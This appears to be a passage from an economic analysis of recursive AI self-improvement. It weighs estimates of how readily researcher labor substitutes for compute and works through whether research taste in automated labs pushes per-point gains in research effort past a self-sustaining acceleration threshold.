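The value of volume also depends on how easily researchers can substitute thought for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity of substitution from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They based the estimate on how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if labor can readily replace compute and 0 if it can't replace it at all.

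Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58 when they counted compute directly. At that value, with labor and compute weighted equally, a hundredfold increase in labor would raise research effort about 35 times. But experiments also need more compute as leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a hundredfold increase in labor alone would add nothing. The AI Futures model's median setting corresponds to about 0.87, between the two estimates.

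The second estimate is especially doubtful. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this keeps the number of frontier experiments in their data essentially constant. They also treated all labor as equally good, so their data can't show how much compute a better choice of experiments would save. The wide spread of compute multipliers on TasteVal suggests a better choice can save a great deal.

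Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. After a rise of 16 ECI points, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16), below that threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. They mention lack of taste as a possible bottleneck but leave modeling it to future work.

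Jaffe and Sherburn added taste to this calculation. At one doubling per 4.6 points, better judgment makes experimental compute about 15% more productive per point (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151). In a fully automated laboratory, the total gain in research effort per point is

0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + γ × (share on AI researchers)

where γ is the gain per point in the work AI researchers do with a given amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. If 60% of spending goes to experiments, 40% to AI researchers and γ is 0.25, the total is 0.19, above the threshold of 0.154. This assumes that γ doesn't already include better choice of experiments, which would count the same improvement twice.

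The result changes if people still do much of the research. If a third of spending goes to human researchers, 40% to experiments and the rest to AI researchers, the total falls to about 0.13, below the threshold. At that human share, even the highest estimated γ is too low to reach the threshold once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.
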